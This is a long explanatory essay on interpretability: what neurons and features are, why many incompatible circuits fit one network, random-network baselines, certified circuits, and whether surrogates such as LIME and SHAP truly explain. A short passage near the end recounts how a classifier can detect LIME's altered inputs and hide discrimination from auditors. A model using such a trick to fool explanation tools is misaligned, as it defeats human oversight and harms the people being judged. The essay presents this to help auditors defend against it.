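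In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. An MLP neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running total. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both when the next name should be John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it should be John the Gospel writer. Its output is the same in both cases, although its inputs make it seem to have two unrelated jobs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, though these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

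A model with readable neurons is not necessarily readable as a whole. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in their model's selectable blocks, and its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Nanda also worries about combinations, because a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active.

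### Is a neuron more real than a learned feature?

One clear advantage of neurons is that the network applies its non-linear step to each one separately, so the choice of axes matters. If two neurons receive 1 and −1 and the step sets negative values to zero, they output 1 and 0. If the network applied the same step to their sum (0) and difference (2) instead, neither would change, and converting back would give 1 and −1. The network's own operation therefore treats neurons as units, while their sum and difference are only another way of describing them. In the running total between blocks, a single number has no special status because, apart from some rescaling steps, an engineer could rotate the axes, adjust the weights to match and get the same outputs. Many sparse autoencoders, including those of Gerasimov and colleagues, work on this running total.

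Researchers also don't have to choose a dictionary size, a penalty or a seed to find the neurons. A different training seed would have produced different neurons, but the network would also have been different.

A realist can reasonably conclude that neurons are parts of the network in a sense that arbitrary directions are not, but neurons may not be the right parts for every explanation. In modular addition, for example, only a whole group of neurons gave a reliable signal. Similarly, the teeth of a clock's wheels are as real as the wheels, but an explanation of how the clock keeps time is usually about the wheels. Williams and colleagues argue more generally that mechanisms in the life sciences exist at several levels and that no level is the only real one.

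A learned direction might also play a role in the network's computation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim push activations towards candidate directions and measure the effect, which appears to distinguish feature directions from others. If this method holds up, researchers will be able to check an autoencoder's features without relying on how well they reconstruct activations or how sensible their labels sound.

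Some of the disagreement comes from the word "feature". Williams and colleagues separate the vehicle of a representation, such as a neuron or a direction, from its content, which is what it represents. The architecture supplies neurons as possible vehicles, but people and language models propose contents such as "pointed things" or "John", for neurons just as for autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results show that the proposed contents are useful, though they can still be slightly wrong.

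### Can a feature mean something by itself?

Grindrod approaches content through holism, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. Autoencoder features suggest a rival view in which meanings have parts, so that the meaning of "king" might consist of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*.

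Grindrod argues that the features need not be the parts just because adding them up reproduces the activations. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, some columns would fit several words, and the columns together would reproduce every word, but no column would be part of any word's meaning. Reconstruction alone is therefore no evidence about meaning. Interpretable labels are some evidence, so Grindrod looks at what the features are like.

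Four features contributed noticeably at the word "growing" in the *Moby Dick* sentence. One, for forms of "grow", reached 45 per cent of its maximum activation. The others, for the ending "-ing", the first person and verbs about the body, reached between 8 and 15 per cent. The first feature covers almost the whole meaning of the word, so it looks more like a copy of the word than a component of its meaning. A random sample from another model included features for roofing materials, air conditioning and pilots' credentials, which are also unlikely components of other meanings. Grindrod concludes that features belong alongside words in the same network of similarities.

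However, there is always another direction between any two, so such a network might need infinitely many members. Grindrod answers that nothing meaningful lies halfway between salt and air conditioning. That seems right for salt, but it is an intuition about meaning rather than a finding about the model. Grindrod also accepts that some meanings, such as "tall", may be continuous.

The argument counts against features as the basic parts of word meanings, but it doesn't show that a single feature has no content. A feature could have content that depends on the inputs that activate it and on what later layers do with it, just as a pound coin can be spent on its own but is worth a pound only because other people accept it. Shone and Dunlap's neuron adds "John" whether the text is about passwords or the Gospels. To find out which John the output refers to, a researcher has to look at what else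 is active.

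## Can incompatible mechanisms fit the same network?

If a closed bag holding two books weighs 3 kilograms, each book could weigh 1.5 kilograms, or one could weigh 1 and the other 2. Statisticians would say that the total does not identify the two weights, and a more accurate scale would not change that. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence, apart from differences that researchers have agreed in advance to ignore, such as a change of units. Two explanations are incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and meet the same standards, but disagree about the algorithm or about where in the network it runs.

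Realists have the most to lose here. Someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism has to be able to rule out its rivals.

### Two paths to one output

Take a network with a single input, X, which is either 0 or 1. Two hidden units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals the input. To find the circuit responsible, a researcher sets some units to 0 and checks whether the rest still produce this behaviour. Either A or B alone does. By Barez and colleagues' definitions, each unit is sufficient for the behaviour but neither is necessary, because the output stays the same when either is removed. There are therefore two smallest circuits, and the network's behaviour is no reason to prefer either.

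*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this example to illustrate overdetermination, in which a network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour without the others. It includes a proof that no preference which treats A and B alike can choose between the two small circuits. But a researcher can learn more by forcing a unit to 1 while the input is 0:

| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
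|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation: A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation: B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation: A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the explanation with both units predicts every result. Forcing A to 1 is an interchange intervention, because A would be 1 if the input were 1. So the right experiment identifies the mechanism in this case, and both of the simplest explanations are wrong.

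### Every explanation of a small network

A large network has too many candidate explanations to list, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to list most of the candidates. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. An explanation has to break XOR into simpler logical steps, such as "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", and match each step to the units that carry it out.

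They searched in both of the directions that researchers use in practice. Starting from the circuit, they listed the parts of the network that compute XOR unaided, then looked for logical operations that matched each unit's activations. Starting from the algorithm, they took a candidate formula and looked for units where interchange interventions always had the predicted effect. Each direction failed to give a unique answer in two ways:

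| What was not unique | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly |
| The algorithm in a given circuit | Each circuit had 536 valid readings on average, 45,543 in total |
| The algorithm that fits the network | Both of the candidates they tested fitted perfectly |
| The location of a given algorithm | The two candidates had 159 perfect placements between them |

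When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the circuit-first search, and from 8 to about 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

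Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network in enough detail to check how incompatible its explanations are. Four of the 56 formulas they tried fit it, including "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". These two formulas use the same units and differ only in whether a unit's value stands for a statement or its denial, so a realist could fairly call them one explanation in two notations. Other explanations differ in more than notation, because two units both track whether at least one input is 1 and the first formula can use either, much as A and B can replace each other.

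Many of the circuit-first readings remain possible only because that search did not use interventions. In one circuit, two units, P and Q, feed the output, which can be read as "not P" or as "Q and not P". These readings disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens on an ordinary input. A researcher could create this case with one interchange intervention, by running the network on the input (1, 1) and copying in P's value from a run on (0, 1). The output would then favour one of the readings.

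This is closer to what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls underspecification, in which several explanations fit because the evidence is too limited or the range of permitted explanations is too wide. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict something from data, such as probes and sparse autoencoders, while overdetermination mainly affects methods that intervene. At most one of the rival explanations may be right when the problem is underspecification, but under overdetermination each may describe something real in the network, and the mistake is to report one as the whole mechanism.

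### When the map does the work

An interchange intervention depends on how the researcher maps the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. Instead of assigning each variable to a group of units, researchers now often use a linear map, which first rotates the axes so that a variable can be spread across many units. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear, however, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions:

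1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The network that adds a, b and c shows roughly how this is possible. Suppose a researcher tests the hypothesis that it adds b and c first, although it really adds a and b first. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), so the hypothesis predicts that replacing b + c with its source value, 11, will give 1 + 11 = 12. Because every input produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can compute b + c = 5 from the pattern for (1, 2, 3) and store the 5 in a separate coordinate. The researcher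 replaces the 5 with 11, and the map converts the coordinates back into activations that make the later layers output 12. The test succeeds even though the map, rather than the network, has added b and c. The same method would work for an algorithm that multiplied a by seven and later divided by seven.

The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to report whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. They tested the hypothesis that the network first checks each pair separately. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where the network does its checking. But with non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and with the most complex maps it exceeded 80 per cent even on a network with random weights. For another hypothesis,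 that the network copies the first item and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough in that case.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of completing a sentence that mentions two people and says that one of them gave something away, but stops before naming the recipient. The hypothesis was that the model records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps fitted this hypothesis perfectly to untrained models of every size. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex map fitted the hypothesis to it almost perfectly from the start. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model can't, so the ability must have come from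 the map.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, its accuracy was high on new sentences with the same names but low on sentences with different names. A test on new examples therefore reveals this failure only if the examples differ from the training data in whatever the map could have memorised.

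### Would the method find a mechanism in a dead salmon?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for the number that would look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with an untrained network into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to B copies of the network with random weights, and the p-value is

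p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, none of which matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

In one test, the researchers trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than those on the random copies. In a third test, probes estimated the locations of places from the way a Pythia model represents their names. The initial word representations, before any layer had processed them, accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this figure to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By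 the final layers, the trained model was clearly ahead of the random copies.

So a probe's score can be high because the information was in the words to begin with. Subtracting the random copies' score gives a better estimate of what training added. It does not show which explanation of the trained network is correct, though. In the two-path network, "A alone" and "B alone" would have the same advantage over random copies. The random-network test deals with only some of the ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

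| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, or on the choice of data, seed or settings | The salmon's brain activity |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No partial sum fits the middle layers of the GPT-2 that adds three numbers |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "A alone" and "B alone" |
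| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe can read sentiment from BERT, so BERT must compute it |

Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logical operation. Those networks did compute the operation, so they had a mechanism to find, unlike the dead salmon, which had no brain activity to detect. The result shows that the existence of multiple explanations does not depend on training.

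### Can a realist get back to one mechanism?

An obvious response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. Their Pythia experiment gives this some support, because the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as one would expect if the maps were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that maps should be linear but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may be performing part of the task themselves. And they could miss a real mechanism that stores its variables non-linearly.

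Linear maps do not guarantee a unique answer either. A linear map can turn income and savings into their total and the gap between them, so allowing only linear maps rules out neither description of the bank's network. The 159 placements in the XOR network didn't depend on rotated axes, since Méloux and colleagues assigned the steps of each algorithm directly to units. Restricting the map is still worthwhile because it prevents the map from adding a computation the network doesn't perform, but the remaining explanations have to be compared in some other way.

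Preferring the simplest explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend among other criteria, works poorly when the network is redundant. In the two-path network, this preference rules out the correct explanation, because it has two units, and leaves a tie between the simpler ones. Simplicity also failed to single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they ask why one extra unit should justify dismissing an entirely different account. Simplicity is a sensible way to choose which hypothesis to test first, but training does not always produce the simplest solution.

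Richer interventions are more promising, because they add evidence about the network instead of a preference about explanations. They settled the two-path case and could distinguish the two readings of P and Q. Adding questions can rule out explanations but can't admit new ones, so if at least one explanation answers every question correctly, researchers can't make it unique by asking fewer. But it's hard to know where to intervene. The two-path network had only two units to try, while a large model may have backup pathways that operate only in certain contexts. Interventions can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate in which Makelov and colleagues pointed out that patching can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allowed people to predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer,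 but it doesn't answer a realist who wants to know which pathway the network normally uses.

A realist can also accept redundancy as a fact about the mechanism. On this view, "A and B, either of which is enough" is the single correct explanation, and each of the two small circuits describes only part of the mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give the best evidence that something similar happens in language models. They used a copying task like the induction circuit's, in which a model continues a repeated string of unrelated words. An automatic method searched for circuits in five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies and repeating each search three times, and produced 75 circuits.

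The circuits looked specialised; those for rare words, for example, were systematically larger. But connections found in only one frequency group's circuit also improved performance on the other groups. In the four larger models, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal values between frequency groups without disrupting the copying. As a check, they trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference.

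Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variety to the search method, which goes through connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. When two connections do the same job, small differences in the examples determine which one is kept. The researchers did not examine features within components, so the groups could still differ at that level.

Redundancy explains why there can be many circuits, but not why one unit can have several interpretations. "Not P" and "Q and not P" are conflicting claims about the same computation, so accepting both would be a mistake. There is no rule yet for when two explanations count as the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes a step towards one by grouping all the mappings that lead to the same interpretation.

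### What does a stable circuit prove?

If different examples give different circuits, one remedy is to keep only the parts that recur. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a formal guarantee in *Certified Circuits*. To find the circuit for "crocodile" in an image network, they make 1,000 random selections from a collection of crocodile pictures, leaving out each picture with a probability of 60 per cent. They run an existing search method on every selection. They certify that a unit is in the circuit if the method includes it more than 95 per cent of the time, and that it is out if the method excludes it more than 95 per cent of the time. They leave the remaining units out of the circuit without certifying them either way.

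The guarantee is that certified decisions will stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r pictures, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the voting threshold and p is the probability of leaving out a picture. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the standard guarantee for image networks covers a change to one picture. Anani and colleagues extended the guarantee to 59 pictures by using larger collections and leaving out more pictures.

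On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the certified circuits were correct 95 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits about twice their size. A certified circuit for recognising digital watches kept units that respond to watch faces and dropped units that respond to hands and wrists. In GPT-2, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on three language tasks with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections.

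Some of the image results raise doubts about what the circuits explain. On a set of difficult photographs, the whole network was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time. The circuits therefore disagreed with the network on at least 87 per cent of the photographs, which is poor behavioural faithfulness. The measure also tests each circuit only on pictures of its own subject, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. A circuit may be useful for recognising crocodiles without explaining what the network does with these photographs.

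Stability also doesn't show what the units compute, and it depends on the search method. In the two-path network, a method that always broke ties in favour of A would return A every time, so the certificate would be valid but the explanation would omit B. If the method broke ties at random, each path would appear in about half of the runs. Neither would reach the threshold, and the certified circuit would be empty, even though the network needs at least one of them to produce its output. Anani and colleagues warn against reading a certified circuit as a complete account of a model's behaviour.

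## Why read explanations as idealised models, and when do they mislead?

Many explanations come from a simpler surrogate model and don't try to describe the network's parts. The surrogate usually takes different steps from the network and sometimes reaches different answers. Whether it can still explain the network depends on how much falsehood an explanation can contain, and what kind.

### How LIME fits a line to a network

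The best-known surrogate method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It needs only a network's inputs and outputs. To explain why the bank's network refused an applicant, LIME:

1. makes many altered copies of the application, with a higher income in one and a smaller debt in another;
2. runs the network on every copy and records the scores;
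3. gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the real application;
4. fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the weighted scores;
5. reports the features that count most in the simple model.

For a photograph, the altered copies have patches greyed out. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

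Here f is the network, x is the real input, and the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z becomes less like x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses.

Suppose a network computes f(x) = x² and we want to explain its output at x = 3. If LIME samples only inputs close to 3, the line it fits will be very nearly 6x − 9. This line is a good guide to the effect of small changes in x, but not large ones. At x = 3.1 it gives 9.6, close to the network's 9.61, but at x = 0 it gives −9, while the network gives 0.

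The person running LIME chooses how close the copies should stay to the original. In the earlier example, the score rises with income up to 10,000 and is flat after that. For an applicant on 20,000, copies with incomes of 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 all get the same score, so the line is flat and income seems irrelevant. Copies with incomes of 0, 20,000 and 40,000, weighted equally, give a line that rises by 0.25 for every 10,000, yet both lines are correct fits to their copies.

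LIME can still reveal real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies in its test pictures. LIME highlighted the snow in the background, which happened to appear with the wolves.

### The rationalisation objection

Critics say that a surrogate offers only a rationalisation, a plausible story about a decision that had other causes. Babic and colleagues (2021) call the result "ersatz understanding". Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) quotes Cynthia Rudin (2019) as saying that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", because if a readable surrogate agreed with the network on every input, nobody would need the network. Any useful surrogate must therefore disagree with the network somewhere, and a user who doesn't know where can't trust it in a particular case. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using a model simple enough to read in the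 first place.

That advice is sometimes easy to follow. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* describes a checklist that Jung and colleagues built in 2017, using 165,000 court cases, to help judges decide whom to release before trial. It uses only the defendant's age and any previous failures to appear in court, but it did as well as random forests (large collections of decision trees) that used 64 features. Fleisher agrees that people should prefer readable models where they perform comparably. But the objection matters for tasks such as image recognition and translation, where many developers find that networks are significantly more accurate.

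Fleisher restates the objection to surrogate models as an argument with three premises: a surrogate computes a different function from the network, it sometimes disagrees with the network's output, and a model with both defects probably doesn't give people significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third.

### Falsehoods that help

Fleisher replies that scientific models have both defects too, and people still learn from them. For example, vampire bats that have fed regurgitate blood for bats that haven't, and it is puzzling that natural selection would produce this habit. Biologists explain it with a model of a repeated game, in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The standard version assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No bat population is like that, but these assumptions remove the effects of chance and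 genetic mixing, which makes the benefit of returning favours visible.

On the account Fleisher adopts, a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns and are able to use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in what happens to one thing when someone changes another. LIME collects information of this kind, since it changes inputs and records what the network does. Fleisher finds three benefits of idealisation in it:

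| Benefit of the falsehood | In a scientific model | In LIME |
|---|---|---|
| The model is simple enough to follow | The gas law leaves out interactions between molecules | A line replaces the network |
| People can see what makes no difference | Setting the interactions to zero signals that they hardly matter | Greyed-out regions signal that those pixels hardly matter |
| One pattern stands out | An infinite bat population removes the effects of chance | Small changes are the ones an applicant can realistically make |

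A bad model can have these features too. Fleisher concedes that anyone can make a false model simple, and treats the three benefits as evidence of a good idealisation only when the model also predicts well. The argument therefore rebuts the claim that surrogates cannot explain, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate does.

The comparison is weakest in the second row. A physicist knows roughly at what pressures molecular interactions start to matter, but someone looking at a greyed-out patch doesn't know how much the photograph could change before that patch mattered. The line 6x − 9 is safe to use only because we can see the curve it approximates.

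Fleisher also sets a limit on how false an explanation can be when a bank owes an applicant a reason. If the bank says the applicant's income was too low, income must really have driven the decision. A surrogate can meet this condition even if it misdescribes how the network calculates, as long as it correctly identifies what made the difference.

### Does an explanation have to be true?

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) proposes relaxing the demand for truth further. Most philosophical theories of explanation are factive: they require both the explanation and the thing explained to be true. Without that requirement, the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston would count as a good explanation of fire. Understanding may not require as much truth. Some philosophers require only the central claims behind it to be true,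 and Catherine Elgin doesn't require even that, calling useful idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". Páez argues that people can't get true explanations of an opaque network's decisions, so XAI researchers should aim for understanding instead and judge their methods partly by what users need.

The claim that true explanations are out of reach is the weak step in the argument for idealised models. Páez wrote that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers, and mentioned the randomness in training as one obstacle. But the weights are fixed once training ends, however random the process was, and researchers have since traced some paths, such as the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Settling for less than the truth is therefore optional for some narrow questions, though still close to necessary for most decisions of most large models.

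In the later paper on toy surrogates, Páez denies that surrogates are idealisations in either of the two standard senses. A Galilean idealisation leaves out detail to make a problem manageable, and scientists expect to restore that detail later. Restoring it to a surrogate would give them back the network they were trying to explain. An Aristotelian idealisation strips away everything except the true difference-makers. Páez objects that many different surrogates can be equally accurate, so accuracy can't show that any of them retains the true difference-makers. This objection directly challenges Fleisher's reading of LIME, which is close to the Aristotelian kind.

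But even when there are several good surrogates, there may still be a fact for them to get right. Suppose that, among the bank's applicants, the people with low incomes all live in the same few postcodes, and no one else does. A surrogate that uses income and another that uses postcodes will agree about every applicant. The bank can still run its network on an invented applicant with a high income and one of those postcodes, and the result will favour one surrogate. Also, only one of Páez's three main examples, a decision tree for diabetes risk, came from a black-box model. The court checklist and a list of rules for predicting strokes came from data about people, so their rivals are other accounts of defendants and patients, not of a network.

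### Sullivan's test for idealisations

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the simplification had to go. Sullivan compares it with the gas law, which is also false and which physicists have no wish to correct. Her framework, SIDEs, is a way of telling successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. It has five parts:

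| Part | What the researcher asks | A possible answer for a loan refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the explanation for? | Understanding the refusal |
| Idealisation practice | What kind of simplification is this, and what justifies it? | Leaving out whatever made no difference |
| Ideals | Which values govern the practice? | Simplicity, and finding the real difference-makers |
| Rules | Which test shows that the explanation meets the ideals? | Removing the "irrelevant" features and checking that the network still refuses |
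| User-facing explanation | Does the applicant know what the explanation leaves out? | A note on its limits, tried out on real applicants |

An idealisation succeeds if every part meets its own standard and fits the others.

To assess LIME and SHAP, which scores features by the Shapley method, Sullivan supposes that both practise minimalist idealisation. This allows a model to distort only what makes no difference. She then considers three possible rules, where b is the network and e is the surrogate:

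- **Map:** b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- **Elimination:** removing any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant leaves the network's decision unchanged.
- **Probability:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

LIME and SHAP both fail the map rule. Sullivan thinks they probably distort some things that make a difference. She cites a 2019 comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method agreed with the black-box model only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but people can easily manipulate both methods, which suggests to her that they don't reliably satisfy it.

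The map rule seems too strict for LIME, which is meant to match a network only near one input. The gas law would fail an equivalent rule at high pressure. Elimination suits local explanations better, but two rival explanations of the same decision can both pass. Suppose the bank's network approves anyone with a high income *or* large savings, and an applicant has both. The explanation "income decided it, and savings were irrelevant" passes because removing the savings changes nothing. The reverse explanation passes for the same reason. The network with two paths had the same problem, but with hidden units instead of inputs.

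Sullivan also examines counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change to the input would have reversed the decision. Their defenders say these can't be false, because they come from the network itself. She answers that someone still has to choose a few counterfactuals from a great many, and that the right choice depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to understand the network, an explanation can leave out how features depend on one another in the world, especially if the network leaves this out too. If the purpose is recourse, meaning advice on how to get a different decision, the explanation has to account for those dependencies. For example, an applicant who follows advice to raise their income by taking a new job may lower another feature, their years with one employer.

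Most recourse methods don't try to model such dependencies, so Sullivan counts them as failures. She treats one probabilistic method, by Karimi and colleagues, as a possible success. Recourse can also hide the real reason for a decision. If race made the biggest difference, the advice can't include it, because the applicant can't change it. Sullivan accepts such advice as long as the applicant knows that it doesn't explain why the network refused them.

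As one remedy, she suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond for different purposes. Researchers would need a rule for combining conflicting results, which they don't have. She also notes that several explanations at once can confuse people, so the remedy may suit engineers better than applicants.

### How to fool a surrogate

Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that different methods often rank different features as the most important for the same decision. That alone doesn't prove any of the methods wrong, because they may measure different things, as the gradient and integrated gradients do. It is more worrying when one method gives conflicting explanations of the same decision. When Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to all the input data, the model performed just as well, but several methods gave incorrect attributions.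 Ghorbani and colleagues changed images too slightly for people to notice, and the explanations changed a great deal even though the network's labels stayed the same.

Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that people can deliberately make explanations misleading. LIME tests a network on altered copies of an input, and in lending these often look unlike any real application. A dishonest bank could build a system that detects the copies and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. Slack and colleagues built such classifiers, and neither LIME nor SHAP showed the feature that mattered most. Sullivan adds that their attacks on LIME didn't work against SHAP, but their attacks on SHAP did affect LIME.

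The deception works because LIME's linear model can fit the system's outputs on the altered copies very well and still misdescribe how the system treats real people. A high score for local fit therefore can't rule the deception out. An auditor who suspects it should also test the system on pairs of real or realistic applications that differ only in the feature in question.

### Just-so stories and rival explanations

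A plausible explanation can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, compare untested XAI explanations with the "just so stories" that Gould and Lewontin criticised in evolutionary biology. With enough ingenuity, a biologist can invent a use for any animal trait. The remedy is to test each evolutionary explanation, not to give up on them all, and Boge and Mosig ask for the same in XAI. An explanation should be precise enough that a test could show it to be wrong, and there should be possible evidence that it would explain and its rivals would not.

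They measure how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, given background knowledge B, with a formula from the philosophers Schupbach and Sprenger:

power = [P(H | E and B) − P(H | not-E and B)] ÷ [P(H | E and B) + P(H | not-E and B)]

The result runs from −1 to 1. For example, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours, and produced maps of the pixels that mattered most. The obvious hypothesis was that the highlighted regions were cancerous. A rival was that the network responded to something else, such as bright pixels. The team stained the tissue with dyes that reveal tumours and found that the stained regions matched the maps. Suppose a match would make the cancer hypothesis 90 per cent likely and a mismatch would make it 10 per cent likely. The cancer hypothesis's power to explain a match is then (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 +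 0.1) = 0.8. If bright pixels are the only alternative, that hypothesis scores −0.8.

This was a test of a claim about the network. Boge and Mosig are more interested in claims about the world, and they think XAI can help with these too, by showing which patterns in the data a model has exploited. Their best example comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues (2021) trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on one target in the body from compounds that act on two, and used Shapley values to find the atoms that mattered most. In several compounds, those atoms formed the structure of caffeine. This suggested that caffeine, as part of a larger molecule, causes a compound to act on two targets. The team then found a 2008 study in the literature in which a different set of compounds containing caffeine acted on both of the proteins in question.

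Boge and Mosig conclude that a real connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left. The 2008 study makes it unlikely that the pattern was an accident of one dataset, but it doesn't show that caffeine is the cause, since the compounds might share some other feature. A few compounds in Feldmann and colleagues' data contained caffeine but acted on only one target, so caffeine isn't enough by itself. The models misclassified almost all of these compounds. Boge and Mosig propose better tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a molecule or comparing large groups of compounds with and without it.

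Another of their cases shows how a heatmap can look like a discovery without being one. Wagner and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise a type of tumour with faulty DNA repair, and its heatmaps highlighted mucus-filled regions, which doctors already knew such tumours produce. They needed that knowledge to interpret the map, so the map couldn't also serve as a new test of it.

### Two defences of imperfect explanations

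*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) combines these ideas into a general defence of using post-hoc explanations in science. An explanation may be false in some respects as long as its makers state its limits and test what follows from it, a condition Oh calls bounded factivity. Under mediated understanding, knowledge comes from a cycle in which the explanation suggests a hypothesis, experts interpret it and experiments test it.

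The main example is Klein and colleagues' study of the pancreas in type 2 diabetes. Researchers usually concentrate on the beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on two other kinds of cell and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The team measured the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells, and found that it was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. Other researchers can check this finding with a microscope, without relying on the heatmap. The idea that signals from the fat cells damage the clusters is still a hypothesis.

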